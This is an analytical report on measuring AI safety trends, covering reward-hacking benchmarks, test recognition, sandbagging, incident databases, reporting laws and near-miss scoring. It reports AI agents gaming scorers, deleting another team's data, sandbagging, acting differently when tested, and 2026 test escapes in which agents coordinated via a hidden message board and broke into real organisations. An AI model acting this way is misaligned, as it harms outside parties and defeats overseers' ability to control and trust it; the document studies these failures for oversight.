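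Other tests give some idea of the gap. Besides the factor of 15 that Davies reports, the UK AI Security Institute found much less progress on safeguards for open-weight models. iAfrica reports that these models fared worst in the tracker Gray Swan launched on the same day as the index.

### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the behaviour that refusal tests miss, including that of agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models, though not for every model on every benchmark. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes a high score harder to fake but also harder for outsiders to check.

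Gray Swan's reward hacking test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with every variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

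Twenty models have taken this test. Gray Swan (2026) reports the lowest rates for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranging from 0.7% to 9.5%. But its tracker also lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, which is within that range, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a rate of 62.8%, almost eight times as high. Knowing which company made an agent is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave.

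Small differences among the top-ranked agents mean little. Each agent completes at least 125 runs (25 scenarios, repeated five times), so a rate of 0.8% may come from one or two runs. The gap between 8% and 63% is much harder to attribute to chance. Encouragingly, it shows that frequent cheating is avoidable with current technology. It does not establish a trend, because the tracker is new and the two Google models may differ in size and purpose as well as age.

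The tracker also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models. For chemical misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of single attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure would be about 25% for Astra and 69% for Neon.

### When a model recognises a test

The third premise, that models behave in use as they do in tests, depends partly on test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Tests often contain clues, such as suspiciously few and tidy company files or a conveniently timed email that reveals a temptation to misbehave. A model that has read about such tests in its training data can notice these clues and may then behave better than it otherwise would.

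In September 2025, OpenAI reported on an experimental training run during which the rate of test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%. To see how much this could distort a result, suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. Then:

measured misbehaviour = 5% × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Testers measure 4.9% misbehaviour at a recognition rate of 2%, and about 4.0% at a rate of 20.6%. The model seems to have improved by almost a fifth, although its behaviour in use has not changed. If recognition reached 90%, testers would measure 0.5%, and the model would look ten times safer than it was.

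Under these assumptions, the rise that OpenAI observed could explain a modest improvement in scores but not a large one. This calculation understates the uncertainty, because researchers commonly detect recognition by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and they can miss a model that recognises a test without writing that it does. Recognition may also lower scores, because a model that treats a situation as unreal may be more likely to take a forbidden shortcut and so look worse than it is.

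Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related weakness because models can sandbag, or deliberately do badly. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model with a more complex task, partly because deliberate failures resemble ordinary mistakes. By the end of 2025 the institute had not detected a model deliberately sandbagging during its testing, which is reassuring, but less so if its methods miss subtle cases.

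Monitoring models while they are in use could make up for weak tests, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in many respects.

### Realistic tests and data from actual use

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building scenarios from records of real work, including the clutter, typing errors and irrelevant messages. They can also run each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If the model cheats in 1% of the obvious tests and 6% of the others, the obvious tests probably understate misbehaviour because the model recognises them. If the two rates are equal, either recognition makes little difference or the model recognised both versions.

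More realistic safety tests take longer to build, and in the most realistic setting, a real computer network, a failed test can hurt someone. Each improvement may also be temporary, because descriptions of the new tests can end up in the next model's training data.

The other reply is to look at what models do in actual use, where there is no test to recognise. Actual use can also provide many more trials. If testers see no failures in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Few testers can run that many, but a popular chatbot may have that many conversations in a day.

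Someone still has to notice failures in real use. A convincing false answer looks much like a true one, and a person who gets help with a crime will not report it. Usage data also arrive after release, too late to prevent the first harm, and they belong to the developer, which decides what to publish. The most useful figure would be a comparison of failure rates in tests and in use on the same kinds of task. Outsiders could then at least tell whether a developer's tests understate failure rates, and roughly by how much. Nobody holds such records for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, so judgments about the safety of those models have to rest mostly on test results.

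## Counts of AI incidents

Incident records are based on harm that somebody noticed in the world, so a model can't distort them by recognising that it is being tested. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database contains 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. Whether this increase means that AI became less safe depends on how people record incidents and on how much AI was in use.

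### How the records are made

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a published report of harm involving AI, and a human editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. The editor checks that a specific event occurred, that an AI system helped cause it, that someone was harmed or nearly harmed, and that the evidence is adequate. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

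The harm can be minor. An unjustified account suspension or a court filing that a lawyer later corrects can qualify, but a wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database therefore omits most cases in which a system's own safeguards worked.

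The AI Incident Database counts each event as one incident, however many articles describe it. In 2024 it held over 750 incidents from more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026 its incident numbering had reached 1,618.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the automated monitor works:

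1. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same happening, and the monitor takes the groups that mention AI.
2. Language models label each group as an incident, where AI led to actual harm, as a hazard, where it plausibly could, or as neither. They also label the individual articles, and the most common label wins.
3. Another model compares the event with similar ones in the monitor and merges those that match.

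The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a long-running story can count more than once.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a third record, in which a language model classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity. Because this record draws all its incidents from the database, a rise in both is only one piece of evidence.

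| Record | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incidents and near misses | 233 | 362 | No full-year total yet |
| OECD monitor: incidents and hazards | About 2,700 | About 4,600 | Over 4,600 by the end of August |

The OECD figures come from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They include hazards as well as incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed 17 consecutive events from 12 to 14 September 2026. Nine were incidents, including a battle between naval drones in the Black Sea. The other eight were hazards, all of them warnings, proposals or worries about new products. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of AI, the monitor counted the call and the commitment that followed as two separate hazards. A total that includes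 hazards can therefore rise because people have become more cautious.

### What a rising count leaves out

Anyone who concludes from a rise in recorded incidents that safety fell is assuming that the definition of an incident, the share of incidents recorded, and the amount of use all stayed constant. Changes in the share recorded are the easiest to underestimate.

recorded incidents = true incidents × share recorded

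If 1,000 incidents happen in a year and 10% of them are recorded, the count is 100. If 800 happen the next year and 20% are recorded, the count is 160. The count has risen by 60% while the true number of incidents has fallen by 20%.

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55%. If the share of incidents it recorded grew by more than that, for instance from 10% to 16%, the true number of incidents fell. Nobody knows the share for either year.

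Researchers could estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two lists, as ecologists do when they count animals. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 200, and 20 appear on both, the second list contains 20% of the incidents on the first. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is about 1,000. The method works only if the lists are independent. The database and the OECD monitor both depend heavily on the press and so miss many of the same incidents, which would make the estimate too low.

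The database's editor gives direct evidence that his choices affect the count. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), he describes the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. Reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo had led him to search the local press for earlier cases, and he found a group of them that had attracted little attention abroad. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he was researching and do not measure how often harm occurs in a country. His earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covered 108 additions in the three months to January, but the difference does not show that harm grew.

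Many of the additions are also old. At least 37 of the 148 incidents date from 2025 and at least four from 2024. Adding just these to Stanford HAI's totals would increase the rise from 55% to about 68%, solely because these incidents were recorded late. Some additions go back further. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added a manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023.

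The incident count for the most recent year can make safety look better or worse than it was. If editors need months to find an incident, the latest total starts too low, and a real rise may at first look like a pause. Searching recent news more thoroughly than old news has the opposite effect, because it raises the latest count relative to earlier years even when safety hasn't changed.

Definitions have also changed. The OECD adopted its current method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events, so its series for 2024 and 2025 may mix two methods. The AI Incident Database revised its guide in October 2026. Editors may now record a coordinated campaign and a notable part of it as separate incidents if both records are useful and well documented. A fake video campaign with two such parts could therefore count as three incidents. Atherton and McGregor limit the effect by telling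 editors not to create a record for every post or target, but anyone who compares 2027 with 2025 will need to know about the rule.

The World Internet Conference acknowledges that growth in the OECD's records is not the same as growth in incidents, because coverage, reporting biases and changes in method can affect the totals. Even so, it cites rapidly rising incident numbers as a sign of severity in its assessment of criminal misuse.

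The mix of incidents may be more informative than the total. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. From 2021 to 2025, the share that people caused intentionally rose every year, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. This would make sense if models were becoming both more reliable and more useful to criminals. A general rise in journalists' interest in AI would not necessarily change the shares, but shifts in their interest between subjects could. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gained attention relative to others. For example, a newsroom that starts covering deepfakes may stop reporting on biased software even if it is as common as before.

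### Dividing by use

Even a real rise in incidents may only reflect growing use. An incident rate corrects for this by dividing incidents by exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could occur.

Nobody has measured exposure for AI as a whole, so any incident rate relies on a substitute. One is the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put this at 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. Another is the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which OpenAI gave as 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025.

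| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| EU businesses using AI | 13.5% | 20.0% | +48% |
| Incidents per percentage point of businesses | 17.3 | 18.1 | +5% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 300 million | 800 million | +167% |
| Incidents per million weekly users | 0.78 | 0.45 | −42% |

The rate rises by 5% on one measure of use and falls by about 40% on the other. The 5% rise is smaller than the effect of the late additions. Neither rate is a good one, because the database covers incidents from around the world, including driverless taxi crashes and wrongful arrests, while the measures of use cover only European businesses or a single chatbot. Someone would still have to choose a better denominator, and that choice can determine whether the rate rises or falls.

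The OECD reports on its monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they receive more media attention. Using this share helps correct for a general boom in AI reporting, which raises both the incident count and the total. But it is a poor guide to risk, because it can fall while harmful events increase. If harmful events rise from 20 to 30 while all AI news events rise from 1,000 to 2,000, the share falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the additional news may be about product launches and stock prices.

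Stanford HAI and McKinsey avoided relying on news reports by surveying business leaders about incidents in their own organisations. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% reported at least one. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Many affected organisations therefore had more incidents, perhaps because they used AI for more things or had become better at noticing failures. The published figures do not adjust for how much each organisation used AI, and the survey left out China.

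The number of users becomes a less useful measure of exposure as agents take over work. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day gives it ten chances to fail. If the same person starts five agents that each take 200 actions a day, there are 1,000 chances to fail but still one user. Even if each action were 90% less likely to cause harm than an answer used to be, incidents per user would rise tenfold. AI would appear much more dangerous, although each action had become safer and the increase came from people delegating far more actions. Some exposure involves no users at all. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers were taking part in a test.

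Incidents per action would be a better measure for agents, and incidents per mile driven for autonomous cars. Developers know how many actions their agents take, at least on their own servers, and could publish the figure each year by type of task. A rate for one kind of system would be more informative than a rate for all AI, because the incidents and the usage would come from the same kind of system.

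### Severity and harms that are not events

The AI Incident Database's total counts severe and minor incidents equally. Incident 1492 is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Incident 1503 took place at a college graduation in Arizona, where a system that read out names reportedly skipped some graduates and got other names wrong.

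Severity scales are meant to separate such cases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed an early one. AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* explains that two CSET annotators classified every incident independently. This is slow, and the MIT tracker, which builds on CSET's work, instead has a language model assign scores from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic harm). The tracker now covers 13 types of harm, up from 10 in an earlier version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*.

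It is not yet clear how well the model does this. The MIT team writes that the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the article with the evidence. The team says on another page that it has not completed a systematic validation, and TIME also reports that the approach has not been fully validated. Whether a model or a person assigns the scores, they depend on press reports, which may leave out how much money a victim lost or whether an injured person recovered.

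In the tracker's data, incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. That is more worrying than a rise in the total, but it also depends on the share of incidents that get recorded. Publishing the number of incidents at each severity level is better than adding up the scores, because a 5 is not five times as bad as a 1.

The highest levels deserve the most attention, partly because they leave less room for reporting bias. If a record includes 60% of the deaths that AI helps to cause, better reporting can raise the count by two thirds at most, so if the count tripled, deaths must have increased. If it includes only 5%, the count could rise twentyfold without any increase in deaths. AI's part in a death may go unnoticed, even though the death itself seldom does. A chatbot's role in a suicide, for example, can stay hidden until relatives find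 the conversations, and once one family has sued, others may know to look.

These records cannot capture some harms, however well people report them. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the database's definition of an incident "eventy", so a specific event has to happen before there is an incident. Dependence on AI develops over months. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment in which nearly 1,000 school students practised mathematics, some with an AI tool that could simply give them the answer. The tool improved their practice results, but once they lost access to it they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. An editor could not assign a date and a victim to that harm, or to a gradual loss of jobs for beginners.

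Slow harms sometimes enter the records indirectly, through a published warning or a complaint. The OECD monitor listed as a hazard a study that warned of dependence on language models, and the AI Incident Database has an entry about Meta's use of AI in layoffs, which allegedly selected too many employees on protected leave. Such entries are little evidence of how widespread the harm is. Environmental damage is almost absent from the records. Only one incident in the MIT tracker scores above negligible for direct environmental damage, which may be because no single event accounts for the electricity that AI uses.

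### Duties to report

Laws can raise the share of incidents that are recorded, but mainly for the most serious ones. TIME notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) cover only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table lists the duties of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

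| Law | What they must report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the EU's code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Act does not require publication of individual reports |
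| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports from the office |

The European law also covers breaches of fundamental rights. Once its rules for high-risk AI systems apply, companies that provide those systems, which include some used in hiring, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities.

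California's definition is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. It clearly excludes fraud with a cloned voice, which makes up a good part of the AI Incident Database, and might also exclude a model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

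The official counts will be small and will measure something different from the existing databases. They will also make it hard to compare incident numbers from before and after reporting became mandatory. For example, journalists might uncover 10 of the 40 serious incidents that happen each year. If a new reporting law then raised the recorded share to three quarters while the true number fell to 32, the recorded count would still rise from 10 to 24. A law that reduced incidents would appear to have been followed by a sharp rise. The count may keep rising for several years as companies learn what they have to report.

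To prevent this confusion, database editors could record how each incident came to light and keep publishing the number that journalists found on their own. That series would continue across the change in the law. Editors could count the legally required reports in a separate series and treat its first year or two as a trial period. California's first summary is not due until 2027, so there is no official trend there yet.

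Even when the law requires reporting, the company must first notice an incident and decide that it qualifies. The company may fear that a report will lead to a lawsuit, bad publicity or stricter rules, whereas staying silent is a risk only if someone finds out.

### Honest reports in aviation

Aviation faced the same difficulty. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

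The American aviation regulator then set up a reporting programme, but many pilots were unwilling to admit errors to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party. It removes identifying details before sharing its findings. The regulator generally does not use the reports to punish people, and it can waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The programme excludes accidents and crimes.

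An equivalent for AI would let engineers report failures to a body that cannot fine their employer and that shares the lessons with every developer. But with only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots, readers could often guess which company a report came from. A developer may also regard the details of a failure as a trade secret, whereas airlines gain little by keeping a dangerous runway approach to themselves.

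Confidential reports would not show the trend either. NASA cautions that people submit reports to it voluntarily, so the number of reports does not show how common a problem is. Aviation instead measures safety by deaths per passenger mile, which have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. The industry can calculate this rate because fatal crashes are hard to hide and airlines record how far they fly. AI has neither a nearly complete count of its worst outcomes nor a shared measure of use.

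## Near misses and disasters that have not happened

AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths. Nobody could overlook such an event, so this part of the record is complete, unlike the incident databases. But it covers only a few years, and going that long without a rare event is weak evidence about how likely it is.

### How much a quiet record rules out

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability, *p*, in every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By a common statistical convention, a value of *p* is excluded if it would have given the observed run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives comes from solving:

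(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Quiet years | Highest yearly probability not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Counting from then, the absence of a disaster rules out only an annual probability above about 53%. The actual risk could be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out a risk of 30% a year, because four years without a disaster would then still have a 24% chance, about the same as two heads in a row. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 299 years without a disaster.

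Years without a disaster are some evidence that the risk is low. An observer who initially thinks a yearly risk of 2% and one of 20% are equally likely should, after four such years, put 69% on the lower figure. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 2%, the same four years raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 52%.

The calculation also assumes that all the years are alike, which is not true of AI. If the probability doubled every year, four quiet years would rule out only a fourth-year probability above about 87%. Waiting longer would not fix this, because the early years would be evidence about systems that nobody uses any more.

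### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting part of the plant. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The refinery's injury rate had looked good. In 2007, an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it had the risk of major accidents under control at its American refineries. Even accurate injury figures can mislead in this way because they mostly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts, and the handrails and gloves that prevent those do not stop a tower from overflowing.

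The warnings were in a different record. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious events, and that the liquid had risen too high during most of the tower's previous restarts. BP had not investigated these events.

Frequent small harms and rare large ones therefore need separate measures. Suppose a hypothetical plant has 1,000 minor injuries a year, costing $10,000 each, and a 1% yearly chance of an explosion that would cost $10 billion. The expected yearly cost is $10 million from injuries and $100 million from explosions. If the plant halves its injuries while the chance of an explosion rises to 2%, the expected total rises from $110 million to $205 million. But there is a 98% chance that no explosion happens that year, and the plant's record would then show only the drop in injuries.

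Much of the evidence that AI is becoming safer resembles the injury rate. Fewer false answers and more refusals are real improvements, but they come mostly from different measures than those that keep an agent inside a test environment.

### Scoring near misses

Industries with few disasters to study can examine events in which some of the steps toward one occurred. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires many such events to be reported, even when they came nowhere near causing harm. Since 1979, the commission has also scored these events by estimating the probability that, given the equipment that failed, the remaining protection would have failed too and the reactor core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant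 precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The commission tracks the numbers from year to year.

International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Some airlines score each event by what accident could most credibly have followed and how effective the remaining protections against it were. Some of these events come to light through confidential reports from pilots.

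Suppose, for example, that a company tests AI agents and four barriers stand between an agent and serious harm outside: the isolation of the test environment, live monitoring, the model's restraint, and the defences of whatever system it reaches. If each barrier fails independently one time in ten, an event that leaves three barriers standing scores 0.1³, or 0.001, and one that leaves a single barrier scores 0.1.

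| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Events with three barriers left | 10 | 3 |
| Events with one barrier left | 0 | 1 |
| Total events | 10 | 4 |
| Total score | 0.010 | 0.103 |

The number of events fell by 60%, but the total score rose tenfold. The score is the number of accidents to expect if the same events happened again and chance determined whether the remaining barriers held.

The weakness of this method is that it assumes barriers fail independently. If two of three remaining barriers depend on the same password, they count as one, and the event should score 0.01 instead of 0.001. The method is also harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power, where engineers know what core damage is and have mapped the routes to it. Nobody has an agreed map of the routes from a misbehaving agent to a catastrophe, or measured failure rates for the barriers along the way. At present an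 analyst can say which barriers failed and which held, but can't credibly estimate how likely the event was to end in catastrophe.

### Five cases from 2026

Some of the cases below did harm. They are included because a small incident can also be a near miss for a much larger one. For example, a break-in in which a company lost some credentials and staff time might have done far more harm if the target had been different.

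#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its July cybersecurity tests apart from one another and off the internet. Both measures failed because the agents found flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

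The agents' own restraint mostly failed too. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised it was out of scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also quotes a few that refused.

Staff did little better at raising the alarm. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to remove the board, but testing resumed and the agents rebuilt it within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

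OpenAI had product safeguards and monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not applied either to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's own security caught and contained the attack, and that the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the large-scale attack began, and OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

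#### Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had internet access, although the models' instructions stated that it had none.

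Isolation therefore failed without any effort by the models, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. The models differed in how much restraint they showed. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, convinced itself that it was not, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the host's automatic security removed it. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but does not conclude that they do because there were only three cases and they were uncontrolled.

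The earliest of these events dates from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July and disclosed them on 30 July.

#### The UK AI Security Institute

In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise at the UK institute (AISI), agents took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. No model escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

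The test lacked two barriers, live monitoring and an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The volunteer refused the code. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. It found that no real-world harm had resulted, but judged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI made them public on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

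#### Meta and Google

Irregular's test environments were also involved at Meta and Google. Meta told CTV News in early August that a misconfiguration had given one of its models unintended internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the company's internal systems.

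Google's Gemini broke into three companies during testing in May. In one test, its fictional target happened to share a name with a real business, and the model guessed a password. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised a real system, so the last barrier was the model's own judgement. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity firm Irregular told Google in late July and that Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google's reason was that the model had done no damage. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the newspaper published its story.

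| Case | Failed or missing | Held | Who found it | From event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation, most agents' restraint, handling of early warnings | Hugging Face's defences, in part | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the attack, 10 for its source |
| Anthropic | Isolation, monitoring, restraint of two models | One model's restraint, the package host's security | Anthropic, looking back | Up to about 3 months or more |
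| AISI | Live monitoring, instructions, agents' restraint | General monitoring, a human reviewer | AISI | 10 days |
| Meta | Isolation | Not publicly established | Irregular says it told all relevant developers | About 5 weeks at most |
| Google | Isolation, targets' passwords | The model's restraint, by Google's account | Irregular | About 4 months |

A scorer would rate these cases as serious because the barriers that held were often somebody else's or the model's own. Open internet access in Irregular's environments contributed to all three cases involving the firm, so counting them as independent failures would exaggerate how widespread the problem was and hide how much depended on one supplier.

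### More danger, or more searching?

The near misses reported in 2026 could mean that agents became more dangerous, or that people began to look for near misses and admit them.

The second reading explains much of the count. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) lists 22 incidents since January 2025. By Bouke's dates, 17 became public between July and September 2026, and at least ten of those had happened in June or earlier, one as early as October 2025. (He dates Google's disclosure to August, earlier than the press does, but the total is unaffected.) In another case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September, 98 days after the event.

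Bouke also offers a useful way to separate the two sides of the danger:

chance of a breach at each attempt = chance that the agent oversteps × chance that the environment lets it through

An agent that oversteps once in 1,000 attempts, in an environment that lets 90% of oversteps through, causes breaches as often as an agent that oversteps ten times in 1,000 attempts in an environment that lets 9% through. The published reports do not show which case is closer to reality, because they describe oversteps that succeeded and rarely count blocked ones. They do show that the environments were permissive. In 19 of the 22 cases, agents could reach the internet from environments that were supposed to be isolated. Some of these weaknesses may therefore have existed for years before any model could exploit them.

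The rates also vary widely with the setting. Breaches occurred in about 1 in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, while agents overstepped in 1 in 12 of AISI's runs. These figures count different things, and AISI's come from a single exercise with an open connection. The task matters too. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that tasks no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as tasks that some model had solved. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for giving up on them, might prevent many breaches without making the models less capable.

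But better searching cannot explain the worst event, because Hugging Face noticed the attack without help from OpenAI, and a comparable attack in 2024 would probably have come to light too. Wijk and colleagues found that the group of agents reached milestones that agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, which suggests a new capability. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing of its infrastructure became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

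Most plausibly, the number of known cases rose largely because people searched for them, and the worst case became more severe because agents could do more. Disclosure improved less evenly than detection. Anthropic and AISI published within about a week of discovering their cases, but Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after learning of its own.

A firmer answer would require searching older test runs in the same way and counting the breaches per run for each generation of models. AISI has begun to audit its past tests. METR, an evaluator that employs two of the three independent investigators, also wants outsiders to investigate root causes. The Decoder reports that this would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, covered mainly one week of events and did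 not examine the company's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, but they say the text notes any other removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### What experts expect

Because there are no catastrophes to count and no credible scores for near misses, the remaining measure is what experts expect. Surveys can show a trend only if similar people answer the same question at different times. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

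| What respondents gave a probability for | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of human-level AI being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | Not asked | 10% | 10% |

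The median answers did not change, although ChatGPT appeared between the second and third rounds and researchers brought forward their forecasts of when AI would outperform people. The average answer to the first question fell from about 14% in 2022 to about 9% in 2023 because fewer people gave very high numbers. All three rounds took place well before the events of 2026.

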